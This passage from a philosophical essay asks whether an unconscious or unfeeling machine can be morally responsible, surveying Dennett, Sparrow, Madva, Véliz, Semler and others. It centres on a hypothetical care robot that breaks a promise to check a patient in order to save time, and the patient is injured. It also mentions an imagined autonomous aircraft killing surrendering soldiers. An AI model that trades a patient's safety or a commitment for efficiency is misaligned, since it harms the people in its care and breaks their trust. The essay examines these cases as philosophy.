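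Dennett could avoid the conflict by counting only the good that blame does when the blamed agent understands it and responds. The passage Bernáth quotes from *Elbow Room* suggests this view, since it stresses making sure people realise that others will hold them responsible. This would bring Dennett close to Søvik's results-based theory, which requires blame to influence how an agent deliberates. It would also mean that Dennett doesn't accept the premise in the unrestricted form Bernáth gives it.

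The word "unconscious" is a bigger problem. Dennett calls a being conscious if it has the right higher-order states. HAL more or less has them, which is presumably why he calls it conscious. On this account, his higher-order condition for responsibility comes close to requiring consciousness. In the 1991 book he also denies that anyone could be conscious of something without believing that they were. He doesn't regard experience as something extra that HAL might lack while having everything else.

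Dennett would probably question the stipulation about the care robot. On his view, a robot without the right higher-order states is neither conscious nor morally responsible, and a robot that has them may be responsible but is also conscious.

Bernáth can reply that he is using his own definition of consciousness, and that Dennett doesn't require phenomenal consciousness in that sense. That's true, so someone who thinks HAL's higher-order states could exist without any experience can use Dennett's conditions to conclude that an unconscious HAL could be responsible. But the assumption that HAL could have those states and still be unconscious would be theirs, not Dennett's. It seems fairer to call Dennett a source for the Extension Argument than to say he endorses it.

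### Bechtel and Sullins

Bechtel published his paper in *Metaphilosophy* in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adapts Dennett's idea of an intentional system to argue that a computer's decisions can be intentional, and concludes that computers could be responsible for those decisions. He adds that humans will still "bear responsibility for preparing these systems to take responsibility". On the ward, the hospital would be responsible for how well it prepared the robot for night rounds, even if the robot were responsible for the skipped check.

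John Snapper came to the opposite conclusion in the paper just before Bechtel's in the same volume. He agreed that computers are capable of deliberate choice, but thought they couldn't have the right attitude to their choices, such as regret. On the broadly Aristotelian view he relied on, this means their decisions aren't voluntary, so they can't be morally responsible for them. He was still willing to make computers liable in civil law, and a note to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes his proposal for something like malpractice insurance to pay for the harm they cause. Snapper and Bechtel agree on a good deal, but disagree about whether making an intentional decision is enough for moral responsibility without the capacity to regret it.

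Sullins published his case for robots as moral agents in 2006. Besides replying to Bringsjord, he gives a positive test with three questions, which were already in that year's abstract. He asks whether the robot is significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, whether we can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it an intention to do good or harm, and whether it behaves as if it understood that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent.

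Sullins requires little of a machine beyond its behaviour. By autonomy he means only that nobody else is directly controlling it. Its intentions needn't be real in any philosophically rigorous sense, as long as its actions seem deliberate. Its beliefs about its duties can be "merely apparent", and it needn't have any claim to consciousness. His example is a robot carer whose behaviour makes sense only if we suppose it believes it has a duty to its patients. The robot on the ward seems to meet these conditions. Nobody was steering it when it skipped the check, it did so to save time, and what it told the daughter is hard to explain without mentioning its promise. If it does meet them, Sullins would count it as a moral agent without asking whether blaming it would make the ward safer.

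He also thinks robots that meet all three conditions would have moral rights, so he wouldn't accept the care robot as an agent that nobody can wrong. He thinks robots that fall short of the conditions are more like guard dogs, and that most of the blame for what they do belongs to their owners and operators.

Neither Bechtel nor Sullins offers the consequentialist premises. Bernáth regards this as a gap and thinks they still need to give a reason to hold anyone responsible, human or machine. It is fair to ask this of Hage, who thinks that, on a scientific view, there is no responsibility in the world to be found. But someone who thinks that intentional decisions or the right kind of behaviour are enough for responsibility already has a reason to hold both humans and machines responsible. It may be a bad reason, and Snapper's appeal to regret suggests one way to attack it. But the lack of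 consequentialist premises makes Bechtel's and Sullins's arguments incomplete only if they were trying to give the Extension Argument.

### Those who claim less

Sullins builds on a 2004 paper by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who proposed a "mind-less morality", a way to apply moral terms to artificial agents without first settling what free will and intentionality are. They choose a level of abstraction, which fixes how closely we look at a thing and so which of its features we consider. If we look closely enough at a person, we see only the mechanical operations of a body and no agent. In Sullins's summary of their view, something is an agent at the level of everyday observation if it interacts with its surroundings, adapts to them and is to some extent independent of them. If its action causes harm beyond some threshold of tolerance, we can give that action a negative moral value.

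The care robot would pass easily. It responds to what happens on the ward and rearranges its round. It broke no rule of physics or programming by leaving a patient alone, and the patient ended up with a broken wrist. But we can say that a robot did something bad without thinking that anyone should resent the robot. The method also can't settle whether experience matters. If we choose a level of abstraction that leaves out experience, the robot and the nurse will look alike in that respect, and someone who thinks responsibility requires experience will say that we chose the wrong level.

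Bernáth groups Floridi and Sanders with Bernd Stahl (2006) and Thomas Hellström (2013). He says they all grant machines something like moral responsibility, but with weaker normative implications. Stahl calls this "quasi-responsibility" and proposes ascribing it to computers whether or not they are persons or even agents. He requires less of the machine than Dennett or Sullins does, and claims correspondingly less for it. Hellström writes about military robots, and on Bernáth's reading he too grants them a kind of responsibility short of full moral responsibility. Bernáth also mentions Mark Coeckelbergh, who ascribes only "virtual" responsibility to machines.

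These weaker claims leave the main question open. If a hospital recorded a robot's share in an accident as quasi-responsibility, the patient's daughter still wouldn't know whether it made sense to be angry with the robot. Bernáth similarly says that even if these arguments succeed, they don't show that unconscious machines can be morally responsible in the full sense.

### How popular is the argument?

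Bernáth claims that most defenders of unconscious responsibility rely on the Extension Argument, but this seems to conflict with his footnote saying that only one recent paper, Hage's, openly defends it. The footnote explains why a 2020 review of the field by Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe, which he praises, doesn't recognise the argument as a distinct position. Dennett's version has to be pieced together from several texts, and Bechtel and Sullins supply only part of the argument, so only Hage has a strong claim to make most of it in a single text. Having few defenders doesn't weaken the argument, but it does mean that refuting it would damage the wider view less than Bernáth's introduction suggests.

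Work on the subject has continued at Hage's university. In *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, Waltermann (2021) thanked Hage for comments. The article came out the day after Bernáth's. It concerns legal responsibility, so it isn't a reply to Bernáth.

Later writers have defended the two halves of the argument separately. Søvik keeps the appeal to results, and Semler keeps the claim that experience isn't necessary. Bernáth's objections to consequentialism therefore don't affect Semler's case. She does have to answer his claim that a being without experience can't see why moral rules matter, because she includes moral understanding among the capacities such a being could have.

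## Can a being that feels nothing be blamed or punished?

Semler's critics doubt that a being without experience could understand morality. A more direct objection is that nothing the daughter or the hospital does to the care robot can hurt it, and this would hold even if the robot understood morality perfectly. Bernáth takes this objection from a paper about weapons and regards it as one of the two strongest arguments against moral responsibility without consciousness.

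### Sparrow's argument from punishment

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. It hasn't mistaken them for a threat. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow argues that if the aircraft really chose its own target, it would be unfair to hold its programmers or the commanding officer responsible. That leaves the aircraft, and he thinks we can't hold it responsible either. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

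1. A being is morally responsible only if it is a fit target of blame, and so of punishment.
2. It is a fit target of punishment only if we can at least imagine punishing it.
3. Nothing we do to a being counts as punishment unless the being can suffer from it.
4. A being that feels nothing can't suffer.

Therefore a being that feels nothing can't be morally responsible.

The fourth step is true of the care robot by stipulation, so anyone who thinks the robot could be responsible has to reject one of the other steps.

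The move from blame to punishment in the first step looks obvious for war crimes, but much less so for everyday wrongs. If you forget a friend's wedding, she can blame you, but it isn't her place to punish you. Bernáth links the two by treating blame as a mild form of punishment, or at least as an attitude that comes with some readiness to punish.

The second step concerns whether we can imagine punishing an agent, even if we can't carry it out. A murderer who escapes abroad is still guilty although nobody can reach him, because we know what it would be to punish him. The hospital can reach the robot and do what it likes to it, but it isn't clear that anything the hospital does would be punishment.

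Sparrow considers several ways we might punish a machine. We could dock any wages it earned to spend on its own projects, restrain it physically or through its programming, damage it, send shocks through the electrodes with which it detects damage, or destroy it. He grants that an intelligent robot would probably have states that work like desires, and that frustrating these might work as a punishment, but he doesn't think that is enough. He imagines telling a victim's grieving relative that the machine is "suffering" because nobody has oiled its gears, or because it can't go online to play chess in its spare time. He thinks real suffering would make us feel sympathy, and that if we later found out the machine was innocent, we would think we had seriously wronged it and owed it something.

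Sparrow says in a note that whether punishment requires suffering depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, suffering seems essential. He concedes that if the purpose is to reform them, they may not have to suffer. He thinks deterrence also suggests a need for suffering, but that is doubtful, because Hage's imagined program, which gives weight to the consequences of being held responsible, would avoid a penalty without dreading it. So the third step is secure only if punishment is at least partly meant to give wrongdoers what they deserve.

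A person can be punished without minding it. A burglar who is glad of a warm cell for the winter is still being punished, because people generally mind prison and he could mind it too. His case doesn't show that a robot can be punished, since a robot that feels nothing couldn't mind any penalty.

Being able to suffer isn't enough for responsibility. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who can suffer but aren't appropriate targets of punishment because they don't fully understand the morality of what they do. His view also rules out an agent that has duties to others but is owed none. On his account, any machine we could punish would be a full moral person, and its owners would have to worry about its welfare as they would about a human soldier's.

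His test for real suffering is harder to apply than it looks. He says that machines would need to express their inner states in ways that establish the moral reality of those states, and make the same empathic demands on us as people do. A philosophical zombie weeping in its cell would make those demands, and we would feel sorry for it. If our sympathy is enough to pass the test, the zombie passes and feeling isn't required. If the zombie fails because it doesn't really suffer, then our sympathy was only evidence of suffering, and misleading in this case. The argument against the care robot depends on this second reading.

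### The wrongdoer who feels nothing

In Bernáth's version, blame is meant to change how people behave by making them feel painful moral emotions such as shame and guilt. A being that can't feel them is immune to blame, so it can't be responsible.

Bernáth supports this with an example. You blame someone for what she did, and she tells you that she understands your anger and that you have good reason for it. She sees that she should have acted differently and promises to do better, but says she feels nothing at all. He thinks you would be baffled and start to wonder whether there was any point in blaming her, since it seems you only needed to explain why her action was unacceptable. If what she did was evil and not just bad, he thinks you would stay angry and want her to feel worse. He considers this reaction robust and independent of anyone's moral theory, so he thinks anyone who denies that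 blame aims at painful emotions needs a strong argument.

The woman in the example behaves much like the care robot, which admits its mistake and offers to make amends. But the two halves of Bernáth's example suggest different purposes for the pain. In the mild case, it seems to be a means of getting her to improve. If she will improve without it, it isn't needed, just as nobody needs to keep shouting at a child who has already put the matches down. That makes blame unnecessary rather than misdirected, so it doesn't show that she wasn't responsible for what she did.

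In the evil case you want the woman to feel bad for its own sake, because she deserves to. This is a much better basis for the objection, since the robot can never give the daughter what she wants. But the example doesn't quite show that someone who feels nothing is not to blame. Your anger persists because you still think the woman is to blame, and her calm makes things worse. A defender of unconscious responsibility could say the same of the robot. Bernáth's best reply is probably that the woman is human, so we assume that she could feel guilt and that something has gone wrong with her, whereas the robot could never have felt guilt at all.

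### What is left of blaming the robot

Philosophers disagree about whether blame is meant to hurt. Andreas Carlsson, whom Bernáth cites, holds that to be blameworthy is to deserve to feel guilty, and that feeling guilty is a kind of suffering. On this theory, the care robot can't be blameworthy, because it can't feel guilt and so can't deserve to feel it. Its case differs from that of a soldier who deserves a medal but dies before he can collect it, because the soldier was the sort of being who could have collected it. Saying that the robot would deserve guilt *if* it could feel it means imagining a different robot, and we could say the same of any object, such as a kettle.

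A defender could reply that the robot might have its own form of guilt. According to The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, human guilt is at least partly a mechanism for correcting errors. Criticism prompts guilt, which leads us to revise how we represent the situation in which we chose wrongly. A socially useful robot would have "machine guilt" that does the same job. After the daughter complains, for example, the care robot might give less weight to saving time. That change would be useful, but it's hard to see how the robot could deserve it. Carlsson's theory concerns what guilt feels like, so a painless substitute doesn't meet his condition even if it prevents another fall.

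Michael McKenna compares blame to a turn in a conversation. People's actions can convey how much or how little they care about others. Blame is a reply to that, and the wrongdoer can then apologise, explain or offer an excuse. Much of this can happen on the ward. The daughter objects, the robot admits that saving time didn't justify leaving her mother alone, and the daughter can accept its offer to make amends or tell it to stay away. The conversation can go well without hurting anyone. But it is only a real conversation if skipping the check conveyed how much or how little the robot cared about her mother, and if the robot means what it says rather than just producing suitable sentences.

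Others think of blame as protest. For Pamela Hieronymi, a wrong that nobody has repudiated stands as a claim that the victim may be treated that way, and to resent the wrong is to challenge that claim. Angela Smith, who thinks all moral responsibility is answerability, also regards blame as a kind of protest, in which the person blaming seeks acknowledgement from the wrongdoer, other people, or both. The daughter can protest that her mother's safety mattered more than a few minutes, and if the nurses agree, the protest has achieved something even though the robot feels nothing.

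But protest needs a suitable target. Protesting against a storm makes no sense, because a storm doesn't imply that anyone's safety is unimportant. Whether the skipped check implies this depends on where the robot's priorities came from and whether they count as its own. If the hospital told the manufacturer to put speed first, the daughter should probably direct her protest at the hospital manager instead of the robot.

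T. M. Scanlon's theory requires the least feeling. On his view, to blame someone is to judge that their attitudes have damaged their relationship with you or with others, and to adjust your attitudes and intentions towards them accordingly. If you learn that a friend mocks you at parties, you may stop confiding in him. You may well be angry too, but Scanlon doesn't think blame requires anger. Families on the ward could similarly stop accepting the robot's promises, or refuse to let it sit with their relatives.

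But people also stop using a lift that keeps breaking down, and they don't blame it. Scanlon would have to answer that the families are reacting to the robot's lack of regard for the patient, while people who avoid the lift are reacting to its poor record. This answer works only if the robot could have had regard for her. Scanlon's critics also object that his account leaves out the emotional intensity of blame, and Bernáth, who defines blame partly by its hostility, would presumably agree.

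Of these theories, only Carlsson's rules out blaming the robot just because it can't suffer. This weakens Bernáth's claim that his view of blame is simply common sense, since conversation, protest and estrangement are just as familiar as wanting someone to feel bad. The other theories still don't show that the robot can be blamed. They require it to have attitudes towards the patient and to understand what people say to it, and someone could argue that this takes experience, though that would be a different objection from the one about pain.

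### When blame has lost its point

Semler distinguishes the practice of praising from being praiseworthy. If part of the purpose of praising people is to make them happy, praising an unconscious agent for that purpose would be out of place, because it can't be happy. But she thinks the agent would still be praiseworthy if it helped a stranger because helping was right. She makes the point only about praise, but it seems to extend to blame. The care robot could be blameworthy even though trying to make it feel guilty would be silly.

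According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, nearly all writers on what an agent must know to be responsible think blame is appropriate because of what a person is like or has done, not because of the good it will bring about. On this view, the fact that blaming the robot achieves nothing is irrelevant to whether it is to blame.

The distinction is a weaker reply to Bernáth, who defines responsibility in terms of blame that would be appropriate in principle. If *every* way of blaming the robot were inappropriate, it would be neither responsible nor blameworthy by that definition. Semler could answer that only guilt-inducing blame is inappropriate, and that protest or moral conversation is still appropriate. Or she could reject the definition and say that the robot is blameworthy because it acted on bad reasons, whether or not anyone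 can appropriately blame it. She seems closer to the second answer, since she bases responsibility on an agent's capacity to respond to moral reasons.

Semler gives her own example of a zombie that harms someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. She sees no reason why its ignorance of what harm feels like should stop us from holding it responsible. She accepts that this won't convince people whose theories of responsibility centre on emotion. They might even take her argument as a reason to prefer those theories, because it shows what we would have to accept if we rejected them.

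### Levy, Madva and the zombie

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), Neil Levy mainly defends the view that responsibility requires access consciousness. As Shepherd and Levy summarise it, an agent is directly responsible for an act only if she has access to the facts that make it morally significant, in a form that lets her control what she does. Information becomes accessible in this way when it enters a "global workspace", where many parts of the mind can use it. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, Levy thinks that only such information can be checked against the agent's other beliefs and desires. The care robot would meet this condition if its record of the promise could affect every part of its planning. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, hold the weaker view that consciousness is relevant to responsibility but not necessary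 for it.

Levy's requirement alone doesn't show that phenomenal consciousness is irrelevant. It is only a necessary condition, so there could be others. For that he needs a separate argument about zombies, which Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, sets out in five steps:

1. A zombie has no experiences.
2. Anything we can do, a zombie can do too.
3. What we can do is enough to make us morally responsible.
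4. So a zombie can do enough to be morally responsible.
5. So responsibility doesn't require phenomenal consciousness.

(Levy is in fact a sceptic who thinks luck undermines everyone's responsibility, so the third step is there for the sake of argument.)

Madva objects that the second step begs the question. Many philosophers follow P. F. Strawson in explaining responsibility through the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. If these attitudes consist partly of feelings, zombies can't do many things that we can, such as resent an insult or be grateful for a favour.

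The trouble seems to be that "do" is ambiguous. If it covers only behaviour and the processing behind it, zombies can by definition do everything we can. But then the third step is true only if responsibility depends on nothing else, which a Strawsonian denies. If "do" also covers things like forgiving and sincerely apologising, the third step is easier to accept, but it's no longer obvious that zombies can do all of them. Levy needs one meaning that makes both steps true, and his opponents have no reason to grant that there is one.

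Madva argues mainly on ethical grounds. He finds it absurd, and close to psychologically impossible, to wholeheartedly praise or blame something that he knows for certain will feel nothing in response. He can imagine telling a zombie "good job" to encourage it, but he doubts that this would be real praise or that the zombie could deserve it. He finds it equally absurd for a zombie to blame us, even though its verdicts would be as accurate as ours, since it is our functional duplicate. If the care robot scolded a nurse for skipping a check, it might be right about what she had done. But Madva objects that it would have no standing to resent her, because it can't care about how others treat it and has no feelings at stake. He finds it especially repugnant that a being could blame others while being unable to feel blame itself.

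Madva supports this with two thought experiments. In one, Vera functions just like other people, but blame feels good to her and praise feels bad. He thinks she is less responsible than we are for acting badly. This seems to be the weaker of the two cases. We would feel sorry for Vera and might see little point in telling her off, but neither reaction shows that she is less to blame for what she does. If pain were all that mattered, we could still punish her by praising her. Madva himself doubts whether she is conceivable, because how good or bad something feels is so closely tied to whether we pursue it.

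Zed is an ordinary man who has brief episodes in which all his experience stops, although he carries on behaving like himself. During one of them, his eyes fill with tears and he tells you he is deeply sorry. Later you find out that he felt nothing. Madva asks whether you would feel cheated and want to have the conversation again, and whether Zed had apologised at all. This is a problem for anyone who defends blaming the care robot by treating blame as a conversation, because if Zed's words weren't an apology, the robot's probably weren't either.

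Unlike the robot, though, Zed usually does feel things, so we expect him to feel sorry, and part of our disappointment may come from having been misled. The daughter knows from the start that the robot feels nothing. Zed's case is also about whether his apology counts, not whether he was responsible for the original wrong. Madva thinks responsibility requires the general capacity for feeling, which Zed has and the robot lacks, but not a particular feeling each time someone acts.

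Non-philosophers seem to share Madva's view. He cites a 2015 study by Joshua Shepherd, in which participants imagined humanoid machines that behaved just like people. They tended to think the machines would be morally responsible for behaving badly if they had conscious sensations, but not otherwise. This is evidence about what people believe, but it doesn't show which missing capacity they had in mind, since the machines without conscious sensations lacked every kind of conscious experience, including pain and emotion.

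Madva's epistemic considerations concern what a zombie could know. Perhaps a being that has never felt anything can't understand what feelings are, in which case it's hard to blame it for hurting someone's feelings. Perhaps it can't exercise self-control, because it has no felt temptations to resist. Madva also mentions Declan Smithies, who argues that phenomenal consciousness is the basis of all rational belief. Smithies gives the example that you know whether you are in pain or enjoying yourself because the two feel different. If something like this is right, the zombie's problem is that it may not understand what it did, rather than that blame can't hurt it. Whether this lack of understanding follows is a question about moral reasons.

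Madva's neuroscientific considerations start from Levy's own work. Levy has argued, citing Damasio, that emotion is indispensable to human reasoning because it makes some options stand out and spares us from considering the others. Some researchers go further and claim that everything we see is slightly attractive or slightly off-putting to us. So perhaps a being without feelings couldn't deliberate well enough to be responsible.

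This is the least persuasive part of the case, and Madva acknowledges its limits. Levy says only that these signals might be experienced as gut feelings. People who can't feel pain don't help settle the matter, because they lack access to information about pain as well as the experience of it. A zombie, by definition, has internal signals that do everything ours do. Even if facts about what emotion does in human brains show that no engineer could build the care robot as described, they can't show that such a robot wouldn't be responsible. Madva replies that signals nobody could ever feel might not have the same moral significance, but this is an ethical claim that the brain research doesn't support.

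Madva admits that his own side also relies on intuition. Levy thinks phenomenal consciousness can't matter because it makes no difference to what we can do, while a Strawsonian thinks it must make a difference because it obviously matters. Madva doubts that anyone can settle this from a neutral starting point. He seems right that Levy's zombie argument shouldn't persuade a Strawsonian. But Madva's examples shouldn't persuade someone who thinks responsibility depends on how an agent responds to reasons, so neither has refuted the other.

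### Vulcans

The care robot and the zombie lack both experience and sentience, so we can't use them to determine which lack is supposed to matter. We need a being that has experience without sentience, such as the one David Chalmers calls a Vulcan, after Spock's species in *Star Trek*. By his definition, quoted in Shepherd's *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (2024), a Vulcan is conscious but never feels happiness, suffering, pleasure, pain or any other positive or negative emotion. It may still have serious goals, such as advancing science or helping the people around it.

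Philosophers have mostly used such beings to ask about moral status. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan. David DeGrazia considers conscious angels who have no feelings and aim to do certain things simply because those things are right. He doubts that anything is at stake for them, since they don't care emotionally whether they succeed. Shepherd finds both judgments somewhat compelling.

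A Vulcan nurse, for example, promises to check on a patient at two o'clock but skips the check to save time. She sees the clock, hears the patient's voice, and knows that the patient is relying on her. When the patient's daughter confronts her the next morning, the nurse agrees that she did wrong but feels no worse for it.

If Sparrow and Bernáth are right that blame or punishment requires suffering, then the Vulcan nurse, like the robot, isn't responsible, because none of her experiences hurt. Taken strictly, their objection is therefore about sentience, not phenomenal consciousness. Bernáth conflates the two when he says that unconscious beings can't be punished because they are unconscious and don't feel pain or suffering. Only the lack of pain or suffering supports his conclusion. If so, giving the care robot rich but neutral experiences would leave it as blameless as before.

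But it seems odd to say that the Vulcan nurse can't be blamed. She knew what she owed the patient and chose to save time instead. The daughter could reasonably demand an explanation, protest, and refuse to trust her again. If conscious Vulcans can be blamed, then responsibility doesn't require the capacity to suffer. In that case, we must reject either the third step of Sparrow's argument or the link between blame and punishment in the first.

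We should be cautious about that judgment because we may be imagining Spock, who is half human and visibly has a few feelings, rather than a Vulcan in Chalmers's stricter sense. Such Vulcans may not be possible. Shepherd discusses the view that any sophisticated thinking involves experiences that feel slightly good or bad, like mental effort or curiosity. He suspects this is true of humans but thinks it would be hard to show that it must be true of every thinking being.

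Someone who blames the Vulcan but not the robot needs to explain what neutral experience adds. Jonathan Birch suggests that it matters for a Vulcan's moral status that it registers in experience whether its interests are advancing or being set back. Perhaps blame similarly requires the wrongdoer to consciously register the criticism, even if it doesn't sting. Shepherd's reply to Birch applies here too. A zombie also registers such things, in that it takes in the information and acts on it, so we still need to know why the registering has to be conscious. One possible answer is that only a conscious being can really grasp what it registers. The argument would then shift from suffering to understanding, as it did with the theories of conversation and protest.

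### Which kind of responsibility is at risk

The objection from suffering is mainly a problem for accountability, the kind of responsibility that involves demands and sanctions. If sanctions have to hurt, nobody can hold the care robot or the Vulcan accountable. Some people will accept this conclusion about the Vulcan, while others will take it as proof that sanctions don't have to hurt. Bernáth's definition of responsibility is close to accountability, so the objection is most serious for those who accept that definition and claim the robot meets it.

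The objection from suffering is much weaker against answerability, because a being doesn't have to suffer to give reasons for what it did. If Smith is right that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, the objection gives us very little reason to deny that a being that feels nothing can be responsible. Madva's epistemic worries are more serious here, because an answer from something that can't recognise a reason does little to justify what it did.

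The skipped check also seems attributable to the robot, since it can reflect the robot's priorities whether or not the robot is bothered by criticism. But Carlsson argues that blaming yourself for the kind of person you are means feeling ashamed, and that shame is painful too. If he is right, attributability involves a painful response of its own, which the robot can't have either. Even then, a critic would have to show that a fault can be attributed only to a being that could be ashamed of it. That is hard to believe, because we often call people callous precisely because nothing they do makes them ashamed.

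## Can a being that feels nothing act for moral reasons?

Even if blame doesn't have to hurt, anyone who blames a wrongdoer assumes that the wrongdoer could have acted better for the right reason. When the daughter says that her mother's safety mattered more than a few minutes, she assumes that the robot could have treated her mother's safety as a reason to do the check. A sprinkler that puts out a fire may save lives, but nobody praises it, because the lives had nothing to do with why it went off. If an unconscious machine, however complicated, is just as unable to act for moral reasons, it can't be morally responsible, whatever we think about punishment.

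### Instructions and reasons

In 2015, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser objected to autonomous weapons, arguing that even one that chose its targets as reliably as a good soldier couldn't take a child's suffering as a reason to hold its fire. They compared it to a sociopathic soldier who spares children only because the manual tells him to. Such a soldier makes us uneasy even if he fights well, and we don't want an army of them.

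Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill*, replies that real soldiers sometimes act for bad reasons. He would rather deploy a weapon that can't act for the wrong reason than troops who will probably act for the right one. That may be a good reason to deploy such weapons, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks machines could be responsible, because if the weapon acts for no reasons at all, it is as poor a candidate for blame as the sprinkler.

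It's less clear how much of the original objection depends on experience. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue partly that nobody can write morality as a set of rules or, therefore, program it into a machine. Semler replies that this problem comes from how engineers program machines, not from a lack of consciousness, and that an unconscious agent needn't follow a rulebook. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also had in mind narrow weapons systems that couldn't play chess or diagnose an illness. The care robot can explain why it shouldn't have skipped the check, so anyone who denies that it acts for reasons has to say what else it lacks.

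In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma argues that a moral agent must be conscious. He thinks it must choose its acts freely and know right from wrong. The second condition requires it to understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic principles, notice which facts make a principle relevant, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases, such as seeing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to someone. Himma admits that nothing in this account mentions consciousness, but he thinks every part of it presupposes consciousness. One reason he gives is that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel pride or shame. This repeats the objection from blame, and it doesn't show that a being without shame couldn't notice when a rule applies.

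Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, says more about what experience would add. She grants that we can imagine zombies that give to charity or betray their friends, but she argues that we can't coherently imagine a zombie that is a moral agent:

1. A being that feels nothing can't value anything.
2. A being that values nothing can't act for moral reasons.
3. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.

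Therefore a being that feels nothing can't be a moral agent.

By feeling, Véliz means at least the capacity for pleasure and pain, so her argument would exclude the Vulcan nurse as well as the care robot. Most of the dispute is about the first step. Véliz says that for a machine without feeling, "values" would at most be items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. She imagines a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. On her view, the person's struggle is only an instruction for the robot, not a reason, because the robot has no desire to relieve the person and no idea what aching arms feel like.

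The philosopher James Moor distinguished "full" ethical agents from machines that can work out ethical problems for themselves and act on the answers. Full agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Véliz thinks the two categories are the same, because no machine could work out ethical problems for itself and act on the answers without feeling. Semler's argument implies that a machine could do this without any conscious experience.

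Véliz's case against present-day algorithms doesn't carry over to zombies. She says that you can't persuade an algorithm to change its goal, only reprogram it, and that a killer robot can't reflect on the consequences of its actions and become a pacifist. A zombie behaves exactly as we do, so it could at least appear to be persuaded or to become a pacifist after reflection. Véliz sees this and is more hesitant about zombies. She says it "could be argued" that a zombie's goals aren't its own. If a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, Véliz finds it "unclear" whether the zombie moves in response to that reason. Véliz is much firmer in concluding that zombies are incoherent as moral agents, and that conclusion depends heavily on her claims about understanding pain.

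### Acting on purpose

To act for a reason, a being must be able to act, not merely move. Semler adopts the standard theory, on which an event is an intentional action if the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. She argues that none of these has to feel like anything. Someone who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything. The most popular theories explain belief through inner representations, patterns of behaviour or causal roles, none of which seems to require experience. Intentions may be largely a matter of having a plan.

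Desires are harder, because wanting something often does feel like something. Semler favours the view that a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action. You can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. She rejects theories that define desire through pleasure, because satisfying a desire causes pleasure, and causes are distinct from their effects. Her argument is incomplete, because a pleasure theorist can say that wanting something is being disposed to enjoy getting it, and that disposition exists before any enjoyment does.

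Semler's examples also show less than she needs. She says she has to show only that *some* beliefs, desires and intentions aren't conscious, but it doesn't follow that a being could have them with no conscious mental states at all. Perhaps an unconscious belief counts as a belief only because its owner could bring it to mind. And perhaps you want the marker because you want to teach, and want to teach because it matters to you in a way you can feel. Semler traces desires back in this way and allows that the chain may end in a feeling of fulfilment, but she doubts that this feeling is part of wanting the marker.

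Still, the critic would have to separately defend a theory of mind on which beliefs and desires depend on experience in this way. On the more popular theories, the robot seems to have something very like a belief about its promise, since it uses its record of the promise to plan its round and answer the daughter.

In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, which Véliz and Alison Hills supervised, Semler (2025) argues that existing AI systems don't act intentionally because they have no mental states. She thinks it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to them, even if they give reliable answers, because this replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. She therefore largely agrees with Purves, Jenkins and Strawser about existing machines, but she doesn't think lack of consciousness is what disqualifies them.

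### Knowing what pain is

Toddlers can act, but they aren't moral agents because they lack moral concepts, such as wrongness. For Semler, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and appropriately, which takes more than simply using the word. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should also be able to tell a moral rule from a convention, such as a dress code.

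Abstract concepts like equality don't seem to involve experience, and you can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any. Pain is a harder case, because it seems that someone who has never felt pain doesn't know what it is. Semler answers that there is also a third-person concept of pain, which we use when somebody else is hurt. A being with only this concept could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. The only thing it wouldn't know is what pain feels like, and Semler thinks it doesn't need that to know what its obligations are and how to fulfil them.

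Semler considers an objection from Raffaele Rodogno, who compares "morally wrong" with "red". He imagines a blind person with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches. She could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but he thinks she couldn't grasp how colours relate to moods, because those connections depend on how the colours look. Similarly, he thinks we need moral emotions to fully grasp what "wrong" means. Semler replies that the blind person still has the concept of red. The blind person can learn that blue makes people feel calm, and might even work out that red suggests anger because people associate it with fire and blood.

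Her reply to Rodogno seems right, but a critic could instead say that the third-person concept of pain gets its meaning from the first-person one. When you see a patient clutching her wrist, you assume she is in the same kind of state you were in when you hurt yours. A zombie has never felt pain, so it can't mean this. It uses the word "pain" for the internal state that makes it scream and pull its hand off the stove. If its concept covers any state with those effects, then the concept applies to zombies as much as to people, and it leaves out how pain feels, which is a large part of why causing pain is wrong.

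The care robot has an advantage here, because the nurses can tell it that patients feel something that it doesn't. It would then be like the blind person, who can talk about red things because other people can see them. There is nothing wrong with borrowing a concept like this, as most of us do with the concept of an electron. But it means the robot takes other people's word that pain is bad. Semler says such a being would know that pain is bad, but says little about how it could see this for itself. Without seeing it for itself, the robot may still have the concept, but its understanding of it could be much poorer.

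### Responding to reasons

Semler thinks an agent responds to moral reasons if it notices the morally relevant features of its situation, treats them as reasons, and can change its decision because of them. Suppose a man can take a short route home that would injure a bystander, or a longer one that wouldn't. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury against taking the short route, and be able to choose the longer one because of it. Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee having the others. Someone may know that pain is a reason to stop but be bad at recognising it in people's faces.

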